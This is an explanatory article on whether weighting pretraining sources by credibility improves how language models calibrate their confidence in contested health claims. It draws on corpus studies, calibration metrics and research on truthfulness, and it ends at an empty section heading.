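# Source credibility in pretraining data and how language models treat contested health claims

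## What source weighting and health calibration mean

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their factual content from text on the open web. Their health text comes from medical journals, government agencies, supplement shops, news sites, patient forums and personal blogs, which often disagree. Source weighting means changing how much of each publisher's text a model is trained on, or in what form, according to how reliable the publisher is. Health calibration means that the confidence a model expresses in a health claim matches how often such claims turn out to be right, or how strong the evidence for them is. Whether source weighting improves health calibration is an open question, and the answer matters for patients. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) point out in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that more and more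 patients ask AI systems about their health, and that these systems are trained on text that includes outdated and incorrect material.

### How a model learns from its sources

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts each document into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Written as a quantity to minimize, the loss over a body of text is

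$$L = -\sum_{d} w_d \sum_{t} \log p(x_{d,t} \mid x_{d,<t})$$

where $x_{d,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of document $d$, $x_{d,<t}$ is everything before it in the document, and $w_d$ is a weight on the document. In ordinary pretraining $w_d$ equals 1 for every document. The publisher appears nowhere in the formula, so a token from a medical journal counts exactly as much as a token from a shop. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, contrast this with human readers, who adjust for where a text comes from, while language models process all content "as equivalent samples".

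When every token has equal weight, a source's influence grows with the volume of its text. A shop with a thousand slightly different product pages contributes far more to the loss than the one trial report those pages misdescribe. However, documents often contain cues to their origin, such as sample sizes and confidence intervals in an abstract or a price on a product page. A model could in principle pick up on these cues without anyone pointing them out.

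### Filtering, upweighting and tagging

Probiotics, the live bacteria sold in capsules and drinks, are used to prevent diarrhea in children on antibiotics. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) use this remedy as a worked example in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, part of the handbook of Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Across seven studies of children under five, 22.3% had diarrhea without probiotics and 8.9% with them. Across four studies of older children, the figures were 11.2% and 9%, and the range of plausible effects included no benefit. A journal abstract would report these numbers with their qualifications, while a supplement shop's page might claim that probiotics stop antibiotic diarrhea at any age. A training corpus might contain 20 such abstracts and 80 such shop pages, all of the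 same length.

Filtering removes documents from the corpus, which is the same as setting $w_d$ to 0. Developers usually score documents with a model called a quality classifier and drop those that score low. Gao and colleagues, for one of their comparison runs, kept the top 70% of documents by such a score. A filter based on source credibility would delete the 80 shop pages and keep the 20 abstracts. The model would then train on a fifth as much text about the remedy and have no examples of the exaggerated claim, which a user may well raise later.

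Upweighting sets $w_d$ above 1 for chosen sources, in practice by showing their documents more often during training. If the developer shows each abstract four times, the abstracts make up half of the training examples on probiotics instead of a fifth. Showing each one sixteen times would raise their share to 80%, but most of the training on probiotics would then repeat the same 20 texts. The shop pages stay in the corpus in both cases.

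Tagging leaves the counts unchanged and adds information about the source to the text. Gao and colleagues began each document with a line giving its web domain. The model learns to predict each token from this tag, $c_d$, and the document's earlier tokens, which is written $p(x_{d,t} \mid c_d, x_{d,<t})$. The loss covers only the document's tokens, so the model is trained to use tags but not to produce them. It still learns the exaggerated claim from the 80 shop pages, but as the kind of text that follows a shop's domain. Models trained only on tagged text do worse when a prompt has no tag, so Gao and colleagues ended with a cooldown, using untagged text for the last 10% of training.

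A domain tag, such as a journal's web address, identifies a publisher but doesn't rate its reliability, so a model would have to infer that from the rest of the corpus. A developer could instead tag each document with a credibility score, which supplies the rating directly, but the rating then depends on the judgment of whoever assigned it.

### Credible sources and true claims

All three interventions operate on sources, while calibration concerns individual claims. Source credibility is a judgment about how reliable a publisher's factual claims are in general, and a credible publisher can still get a particular claim wrong. For example, a filter that admits everything from the domain of *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, would admit a 1998 study that purported to link vaccines to autism. The study later proved fraudulent and the journal retracted it, as the head of the World Health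 Organization (WHO) recalled in the UN's *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER* (2025).

A more recent case is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page on autism. An earlier version, quoted by Good Morning America, said studies had shown "no link" between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the agency rewrote the page to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, a claim scientists regard as baseless, according to Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*. On the rewritten page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC now calls the denial of any link "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that existing research has yet to exclude one.

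The CDC's new text cites real gaps. Official US reviews from 1991 to 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. But a gap in the studies of one vaccine is not evidence of harm, and the CDC acknowledges on the same page that reviewers rate the evidence against a link as strong for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Observational research can also hardly ever meet the demand that studies exclude every possible contribution. In the month of the rewrite, a WHO expert committee reviewed 31 studies published since 2010 and again found no causal link, as UN News reported in *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025).

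Copies of the page from before and after the rewrite carry the same domain, so source weighting that favors the CDC upweights both, and a domain tag does not distinguish them. Filtering by source can also cause the opposite error. A shop's claim that "probiotics may help prevent diarrhea in children taking antibiotics" is about right, but a source filter deletes it along with the others.

### Three kinds of contested claim

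Here, a health claim is contested when public sources disagree about it. They can disagree for different reasons, and how a well-calibrated model should treat the claim depends on the reason.

Some health claims are settled by science but disputed in public, and the standard example is the claim that vaccines cause autism. WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) found no causal link, as had several reviews between 2002 and 2012. A model should therefore answer confidently, and one that reports an ongoing scientific debate is miscalibrated even though it sounds careful. Source weighting is most obviously useful here, because the publishers that people usually call credible have mostly agreed. How much it can help depends partly on how often the corpus endorses the false claim.

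Some contested claims are **scientifically open**, such as those about probiotics for children over five. Giving more weight to credible sources cannot produce a yes-or-no answer, because the most credible sources do not have one. The best result would be a model that conveys this uncertainty. Training on shop pages puts that result at risk, and training on single trials, each with its own positive or negative headline, might too.

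Some health claims are contested because official advice changed, so credible publishers contradict their own earlier pages. When new trials prompted the change, the older pages are out of date, however reliable they once were. Advice can also change without new evidence. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported that his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had produced no evidence of a connection. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, reported that the CDC had by then edited its autism page again but still described the statement that vaccines "do not cause" autism as not evidence-based.

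After a change like that, "What does the CDC recommend?" and "What does the evidence show?" have different answers. The newest official page answers the first question but may be misleading about the evidence. To handle this, a model needs dates, which domain tags and credibility scores don't provide. A claim can also be of more than one kind. The science on the autism claim is still settled, but officials reversed their position on it in November 2025.

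### Calibration when the answer is known

For settled claims the measurement is fairly standard. Let $C$ be the model's confidence that a claim is true, between 0 and 1, and let $Z$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the usual definition of perfect calibration:

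$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C$$

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the claims it assigns 80% confidence should be true. Its confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to its answer tokens, from its internal activations, from how often it repeats an answer when asked several times, or from a number it writes out. These measures can differ, so a calibration result applies only to the measure used.

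Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ claims into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are true and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their mean confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error claim by claim:

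$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model holds ten health claims at 90% confidence and seven are true. All ten fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which gives (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Two other ways of rating the same ten claims make a useful comparison:

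| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% to all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 90% to the seven true, 10% to the three false | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The flat 70% confidence gets a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which claims to believe. Wang and colleagues warn that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the ECE to zero. The Brier score avoids this problem because, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, it also penalizes a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. A health evaluation that reports only ECE could therefore give a good score to a model that assigns the same middling confidence to vaccine myths and vaccine facts.

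Ten claims are also far too few to judge whether the model is well calibrated. Even if its 90% confidence were exactly right and the claims were independent, seven or fewer of the ten would be true about 7% of the time.

### Evidence grades for open questions

Both formulas need $Z$, which nobody knows for an open question. The substitute is the strength of the evidence. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a scale widely used in medicine, sorts the evidence on a given outcome into four levels of certainty. The meanings below follow a Cochrane review, *Patient education interventions for the management of inflammatory bowel disease*, and the wording follows Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *Core GRADE 2*.

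| Certainty | What it means | Wording for a benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | "improves" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could differ substantially | "likely improves" |
| Low | It may differ substantially | "may improve" |
| Very low | It probably differs substantially | "very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, and publication bias (studies with unwelcome results staying unpublished). For probiotics in children under five, Schünemann and colleagues give a moderate rating, because the trials lost track of many participants, and write that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhea. For older children,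 imprecise estimates reduce the rating further, to low, and they write that probiotics "may decrease" it. The shop's promise is therefore overconfident for both groups, and more so for older children.

A certainty rating applies to the exact wording of a claim. Guyatt and colleagues discuss trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole range shows a benefit, so imprecision is no reason to doubt that the drugs reduce deaths. But if only a reduction of 10 or more per 1,000 counts as important, the range includes reductions too small to qualify, so certainty in an *important* reduction is lower. There can also be high certainty that a treatment has little or no benefit, and it would then be wrong to tell a patient that it "may help".

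GRADE's levels are not probabilities, and "moderate" does not mean, say, 75%, so they can't be used in the Brier formula. Lacombe and colleagues instead hid the grade that experts had assigned to a statement and asked models to supply it. They scored exact matches and, on climate statements, the average distance above or below the experts on a scale from 0 (low confidence) to 3 (very high). Their health test used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has sorted into groups from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". These groups make it possible to score answers to open questions, but they form an imperfect scale because one of the middle groups, "not classifiable", indicates missing knowledge, while its neighbors indicate evidence for or against a hazard.

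### From training data to stated confidence

Source weighting can improve what a patient reads only if its effect carries through several steps. First, a developer's data choice, such as deleting the shop pages, has to change the learned belief, which here means the answers the pretrained model favors when a claim is phrased in many different ways. The choice may not change that belief, because the same promise about probiotics could still appear in forums and news stories, or because 20 abstracts could be too little text to teach the model anything.

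The belief must then show in the confidence the assistant states after post-training, which includes stages such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. This step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Wang and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, stated confidence can stay clustered at high values through reinforcement learning. A model might learn from the abstracts that the evidence for older children is weak and still state 95% confidence when answering a parent. Post-training might also teach a model to hedge on every medical question, whatever its pretraining data. Its answers would then seem well calibrated on probiotics but be poorly calibrated on vaccines.

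No known experiment follows one corpus through all of these steps. Gao and colleagues changed the pretraining text but measured general question answering and toxic language. Lacombe and colleagues compared finished models against expert grades but did not change the training data.

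## What theory predicts when sources disagree

On the simplest theory, a language model that learns from conflicting documents reproduces the conflict in proportion. Among the documents that take a side on a health claim, let $R$ be the share that endorse it, known as the support ratio. If the model gives probability $q$ to endorsing the claim, its average loss at the point where a document takes a side is

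$$L(q) = -R\log q - (1-R)\log(1-q)$$

This loss is lowest at $q = R$. So if 31% of the documents endorse a claim, a model that only matches frequencies endorses it with probability 31%, whether or not the claim is true.

Models can come close to this. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four models after further training on biographies that contradicted each other. GPT-2 XL gave the two conflicting answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and in each of the other three models the two probabilities differed by at most 0.02. Where the biographies did not conflict, the single answer got a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

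Frequency matching describes the model's probabilities, which may differ from what a user sees. If the software always picks the more likely answer, the output never endorses a claim the model gives a 31% probability and always endorses one it gives 64%. Lowering the probability from 31% to 10% would then leave the answer unchanged, but it would still matter for calibration because the model would give that answer a higher probability.

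### The arithmetic of source weighting

A corpus is a mixture of sources, so its support ratio is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_s w_s n_s r_s}{\sum_s w_s n_s}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of documents from source $s$ that take a side, $r_s$ is the support ratio among them, and $w_s$ is the weight the developer gives the source. Changing the weights changes $R$ only if some sources endorse the claim more often than others.

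For the claim that vaccines cause autism, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimate a support ratio of 31% in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Predicting the effect of source weighting also requires knowing which sources the documents on each side come from. Suppose that 80% of the endorsing documents and 20% of the opposing ones come from low-credibility sources. This split is an assumption for the sake of the example. Jia and colleagues found that support for disputed medical claims comes mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, which fits the direction of the assumption but says little about its size. Out of every 100 documents that take a side, the split gives:

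| Source | Endorse | Oppose | Support ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-credibility | 24.8 | 13.8 | 64% |
| Credible | 6.2 | 55.2 | 10% |
| All | 31 | 69 | 31% |

Dropping the low-credibility sources leaves 6.2 endorsing documents out of 61.4, so the model's probability falls to about 10%. The filter also deletes 13.8 documents that correctly reject the claim, such as blog posts debunking it.

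Tripling the weight of the credible sources gives (3 × 6.2 + 24.8) / (3 × 61.4 + 38.6), or about 19%. Adding more weight lowers the figure by less and less. A tenfold weight gives 13%, and no weight can bring the figure below the 10% found in the credible sources.

Tagging teaches the model both ratios, so it endorses the claim 10% of the time after a credible tag and 64% of the time after a low-credibility one. Without a tag, it goes back to 31% unless it can infer from the text what kind of source it is continuing. Users' questions normally arrive without a tag, so the model's answers to them depend heavily on whether it can make that inference.

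The predictions depend heavily on the assumed split:

| Low-credibility share of endorsing / opposing documents | Drop low-credibility sources | Triple credible sources | Low-credibility tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% / 10% | 5% | 16% | 80% |
| 80% / 20% | 10% | 19% | 64% |
| 60% / 40% | 23% | 27% | 40% |
| 50% / 50% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

In the last row, credibility is unrelated to the claim, so source weighting has no effect. The table also assumes that the developer labels every source correctly and that all documents are equally long. Labeling errors would move the results toward 31%.

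### When credible sources mislead

Lowering the model's confidence from 31% to 10% improves calibration here because the claim is false. The claim's contribution to the Brier score, the squared error introduced earlier, falls from 0.10 to 0.01. If the claim were true, the same change would raise its contribution from 0.48 to 0.81.

A developer weights sources for thousands of claims at once, so the benefit of doing so depends on how often the credible majority is right. Suppose many claims have the same document counts as the vaccine claim, and a share $\theta$ of them are true. Filtering improves the average Brier score only if $\theta$ is below about 21%, the midpoint between 10% and 31%. The credible sources, which mostly reject these claims, must therefore be right on at least roughly four in five of them. They easily meet this standard on vaccine myths, but not always on new questions.

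Early official statements on how COVID-19 spreads are a well-documented failure. In February 2020 the WHO's director-general called the virus airborne at a press conference and then took the word back, saying he had meant "droplets or respiratory transmission", according to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*. On 28 March the WHO posted a "fact check" on Twitter that said "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) recount in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that the WHO considered it "misinformation" to say otherwise, except about certain medical procedures. Many scientists already thought airborne spread was likely to be significant.

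The WHO slowly reversed its position on airborne spread. It first conceded that such spread was possible but unlikely, began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, and acknowledged in April 2021 that aerosols mattered. None of its web pages clearly described airborne transmission as important until December 2021. The CDC posted an acceptance of airborne spread in September 2020, took it down three days later, and acknowledged the importance of inhaled aerosols only in May 2021. Neither agency publicized the changes much, so a corpus could easily contain many copies of the old advice and few of the correction. According to a press release from the campaign group Long Covid Advocacy, *COVID-19 Inquiry confirms airborne transmission and recognises Long Covid* (2026), the UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry later called the initial infection guidance "flawed" for failing to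 consider airborne spread properly.

Suppose web pages from spring 2020 had endorsed airborne spread in the same proportions as in the vaccine example, with agencies making up most of the credible sources. Filtering would then have cut a model's confidence in this true claim from 31% to 10%. A credibility list that ranked the dissenting scientists as high as the agencies would have reduced it less. The effect of filtering therefore depends on which experts the list treats as credible when they disagree.

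Credible sources can also harm calibration by sounding surer than the evidence allows, even when they turn out to be right. In March 2020 the evidence on airborne spread was still developing, and a well-calibrated answer would have reflected that uncertainty. Under frequency matching, a model's confidence reflects how often its sources repeat a statement, but a hundred agency pages based on one WHO judgment contain no more evidence than one page. Jimenez and colleagues attribute much of the error to a belief, dominant in public health since about 1910, that respiratory diseases spread mainly through large droplets. If they are right, the agencies' mistakes had a common cause, so adding more agencies to the corpus would not have averaged them out.

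### Inferring the source from the text

Frequency matching is only a baseline, and two lines of research suggest that models can do better. Their experiments examine how models form beliefs from training data. None measures how much confidence an assistant expresses in a health claim.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes text as coming from many sources, which it calls agents. Agents that tend to be truthful, meaning consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these agents into a "truthful persona", infer from the context which persona is writing, and continue the text as that persona would.

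Applied to the vaccine example, the persona does the work of a missing tag. If $P$ is the probability the model gives to a credible source, it endorses the claim with probability

$$0.10\,P + 0.64\,(1-P)$$

If $P$ equals the credible share of the documents, 0.61, this gives the original 31%. If a clinically worded question raises $P$ to 0.9, the result falls to about 16%, and if a question in the style of a conspiracy forum lowers $P$ to 0.2, the result rises to 53%. So the model could do better than the corpus average for some users and worse for others.

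Joshi and colleagues first looked for signs that a model makes such an inference before it answers. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations to predict from the question alone whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The model had not yet written an answer, so the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

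They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which covered unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before training and 74% after. Human raters judged 32% truthful before and 58% after. Training on untruthful answers cut the automated score to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not improve it. Truthfulness also improved when the researchers held out whole groups of topics from training, including one that contained health and nutrition.

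One would expect this if fine-tuning selects an existing persona. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and the model may partly have learned to say no. On 83 questions from a different set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, which is better evidence that something general had changed.

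To test where a persona could come from, the researchers trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and each equation began with a token naming the agent that wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents were mostly truthful about every operator and others mostly untruthful. In the other, each agent was truthful about some operators and wrong about others. Probes for truthfulness generalized better to new operators in models trained on the first version.

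A second test withheld one operator for some agents. When the data contained a truthful persona, the model also gave truthful answers about the missing operator for a truthful agent. Without that persona, it gave untruthful answers for the most truthful agent, because the training agent with the most similar record was wrong about that operator. For health text, this suggests that general credibility helps a model only if publishers that are reliable on one topic are usually reliable on others. It also suggests that a model could extend a trusted agency's credibility to the one subject on which the agency is wrong.

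The arithmetic data was easier than web text because the agent tokens worked as perfect tags, while a model that learns from web pages has to infer the source from style and content. Another set of probes showed that the small models stored both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was writing. If large models do the same, tagging or upweighting would affect which answer a model gives, but a prompt could still elicit the false one.

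Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that the inference can arise without any cue from style. Their training examples contained two facts, both correct with probability $\rho$ and otherwise both random. A model that works out from the first fact whether the example is truthful can predict the second one better. With many possible answers, the saving in loss approaches

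$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are truthful but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer model learned to separate true from false examples after about 7,500 batches of training. It had memorized the facts within about 1,000.

Pretrained models show a related effect. Llama 3 8B assigned less than a quarter as much probability to the correct answer to a factual prompt after two false sentences as it did after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of events labeled "certain-false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, not errors by the journalist.

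In this theory, "truth" means the most frequent answer in the training data. Where most documents endorse a myth, the same mechanism would lead a model to treat the myth as true and its debunkers as unreliable. Source weighting could help most in these cases, if it made the correct answer the majority one.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The other account is that models might favor correct answers because they compress better than random errors. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text, and one correct rule can summarize thousands of correct answers, while random mistakes have to be memorized one by one. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each mathematical problem appeared once with a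 correct solution and once with a corrupted one. The errors were either random or produced by consistently applying one false rule.

The result depends on how one measures the model's preference. The usual method compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half divide evenly among four different errors. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each error 12.5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every error that the corpus generator could produce:

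$$S = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_N}$$

Here $S$ is the correct answer's share, $p_0$ is its probability, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities of the $N$ possible errors. Frequency matching scores 50% on this measure. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59%. The same model scored much higher by the usual methods. The correct answer had 77.6% of the probability against the one error in the corpus, and it won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons. The model's preference for truth was modest, and it did not appear in smaller models trained on the same corpus.

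When the false answers followed a consistent rule, models of every size in the main experiments showed no preference for the correct answer. They chose it in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and most of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when the two answers were equally long. Models favored whichever system was more frequent, preferring the false one in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the data and in 90% when it made up 80%. They also failed to correct consistent substitutions in Wikipedia text, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan".

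These results do not establish that compression is the cause. In two experiments, Krestnikov varied how complicated the false system was, and the correct answer's share stayed flat or fell, so he withdrew the compression claims he had made in an earlier version. The predictability of the errors mattered more. He compared random wrong answers with wrong answers that depended on a digit in the problem, which a model could learn to predict. In models with at least 418 million parameters, the correct answer's share was about 55% with random errors and about 43% with predictable ones. The drop may reflect less probability on the correct answer more than a preference for the false one, since the models still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular error in the corpus. The correct answer also won against one consistent false rule of a different design, and the reason is unclear.

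If the pattern holds for health text, models would partly discount scattered mistakes, such as a different wrong dose on every page, even without source weighting. They would not discount a myth that thousands of pages repeat in the same form, such as "vaccines cause autism." The WHO's early position on airborne spread was equally consistent. Filtering and upweighting would help most against such consistent errors, provided the sources they favor do not share them. This extrapolates from small models and mostly mathematical text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models.

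### Checkpoints that alternate between truth and "truthiness"

Both accounts suggest that a large model, given enough data, should learn to judge claims by something better than how plausible they sound. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, using checkpoints saved during pretraining. In one test, each prompt contained obviously true and obviously false claims with correct labels, followed by a claim for the model to judge. These final claims were drawn from 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that relied on how plausible a claim sounds would do badly on this test.

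Performance rose and fell during training as the models switched between answering with what is true and answering with what sounds true, or "truthiness". Some switches were abrupt. On a different test in the suite, OLMo3-32B went from 81% accuracy to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period, and the jumps remained when the researchers measured probabilities instead of accuracy. Larger models used the better strategy more often, but they also switched back and forth.

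Frequency matching alone has trouble explaining this. The training data was in random order, so the support ratio for a claim about Mercury should hardly have changed from one checkpoint to the next. The persona account explains more, because a model could have learned both a feature for truth and a feature for sounding true. Both fit the labeled examples, where the two agree. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind their persona may be superficial, and in these results even a useful feature does not consistently determine the model's output. The persona hypothesis explains how a model could learn to recognize truthful text, but not why it would use that ability at one checkpoint and not at the next.

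The compression account has less support if it means that simpler solutions win over time. On other tests in the suite, Wen and colleagues found that checkpoints that generalized well could be either simple or complex by their measures. They propose that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevails. In a small experiment, they continued pretraining on data chosen to favor one type of mechanism, and the model's behavior stabilized in that direction. That experiment used an arithmetic test, so it is unknown whether credible health text could stabilize judgments of truth in the same way.

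The jumps also complicate any experiment on source weighting. If a model trained on filtered text rejects more health myths than one trained on unfiltered text, the difference could come from the filter or from when each run stopped. Comparing several checkpoints from each run would help separate these two causes.

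## What health claims training corpora contain

The 31% support ratio in the worked example comes from a study of false health claims by Jia and colleagues, who also examined what kinds of publisher endorse such claims. They used the open corpora Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and C4 (0.15 trillion). Their study links the content of a corpus to a model's answers, but it does not change the weight of any source or measure confidence.

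### Counting documents for and against a claim

The researchers chose 12 pairs of keywords, each standing for one disputed or debunked claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each pair they searched a corpus for documents containing both terms. The two terms often appeared on the same page without having anything to do with each other, so the researchers kept only documents where they occurred within 200 characters, up to a limit of 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labeled each of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown. If $E$, $A$ and $U$ are the numbers of documents with these three labels, the support ratio is

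$$R = \frac{E}{E + A}$$

To estimate how many documents in the whole corpus support the claim, they scaled up from the sample:

$$\hat{E} = \frac{E}{E + A + U}\; k\, T$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the estimate, $T$ is the number of documents with both keywords, and $k$ is the share of the scanned documents in which the keywords were close together. Suppose a million documents contain both keywords, the keywords are close together in 20% of them, and GPT-4o labels 23 of 100 as supporting, 51 as opposing and 26 as unknown. The supporting share of those labelled supporting or opposing is 23/74, or 31%, and the estimate is 0.23 × 0.20 × 1,000,000 = 46,000. The inputs are invented, but the results match the published Dolma figures for vaccines and autism.

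The table gives the support ratio for six of the claims, with the estimated number of supporting documents in brackets.

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) | 25% (19,000) |
| Fluoridated water raises cancer risk | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) | 56% (3,300) |
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) | 54% (83) |
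| Gerson therapy, a diet-based regimen, treats cancer | 52% (7,200) | 50% (150) | 57% (1,800) |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% (27,000) | no data | 35% (7,700) |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% (330) | 4% (1) | 10% (390) |

C4 predates the pandemic, so it has no figures for ivermectin. In nine of the 12 cases, most Dolma documents that take a side reject the false claim. The exceptions are fluoride, magnet therapy and Gerson therapy, where a model that only matched the corpus's frequencies would endorse the false claim more often than not.

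These ratios are rough. A ratio of 31% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points if all 100 sampled documents took a side, and about 13 if only 50 did, so the gap between Dolma and RedPajama on vaccines and autism could be chance. Jia and colleagues also found a "shockingly large fraction" of low-quality and duplicated documents. Counting every copy makes sense because a model trains on all of them, but a sample with many copies gives a less precise estimate than its size suggests.

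GPT-4o's labels are another source of error. In a separate test on clinical abbreviations, the researchers found that GPT-4o's grading agreed with that of two human annotators on 98% of 50 examples. They report no such check on its labels for health claims, and it could easily misread a page that repeats a myth at length before rebutting it. Mislabeling matters most for the lowest ratios. If GPT-4o misread 4% of the opposing documents as supporting the claim that vaccines contain microchips, that alone could produce the 4% support reported for it.

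The corpus also contains opposition to true claims. Of the Dolma documents that take a side on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles, 17% are against it. Jia and colleagues trace this opposition to personal anecdotes. A model that matched its confidence to these frequencies would be 83% confident in the claim, which is too low for settled science.

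### How the models answered

Jia and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 11 billion parameters about the 12 claims. Alpaca's base model was trained on RedPajama, OLMo on Dolma and Flan T5 on C4, while LLaMA 3.1's training corpus is not public. They asked about each claim both directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and with a question that presupposed it ("How does X cause Y?"). One author sorted the answers by hand.

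The four models denied the claim in 85% of their answers to direct questions and supported it in 10%. When the question presupposed the claim, they denied it in 54% of answers and supported it in 31%. With 12 claims, each form of question produced 48 answers, so the number of supportive answers rose from about five to about 15.

Models with additional medical training, including Meditron and MeLLaMA, did no better overall. Those two were further pretrained on medical papers along with clinical guidelines or hospital notes. As a group, the medically trained models supported the false claim in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed it. This suggests that adding credible text may not be enough. But most of these models started from a different base model than the four general ones, and some were far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect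 of the medical text.

The support ratio does little to explain some of the supportive answers. All four general models answered that there was no evidence for microchips in vaccines. When asked *how* vaccines contain microchips, Flan T5 gave a technical-sounding explanation, although C4 is estimated to contain only one supporting document. When asked how chelation therapy, a treatment that removes metals from the body, treats cancer, Alpaca's answer implied that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. The RedPajama sample contained no support for that claim. More likely, the models accepted the premise of the question. Source weighting might not reduce that tendency much, since it could come from instruction tuning as much as from pretraining.

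### Support ratios and raw counts

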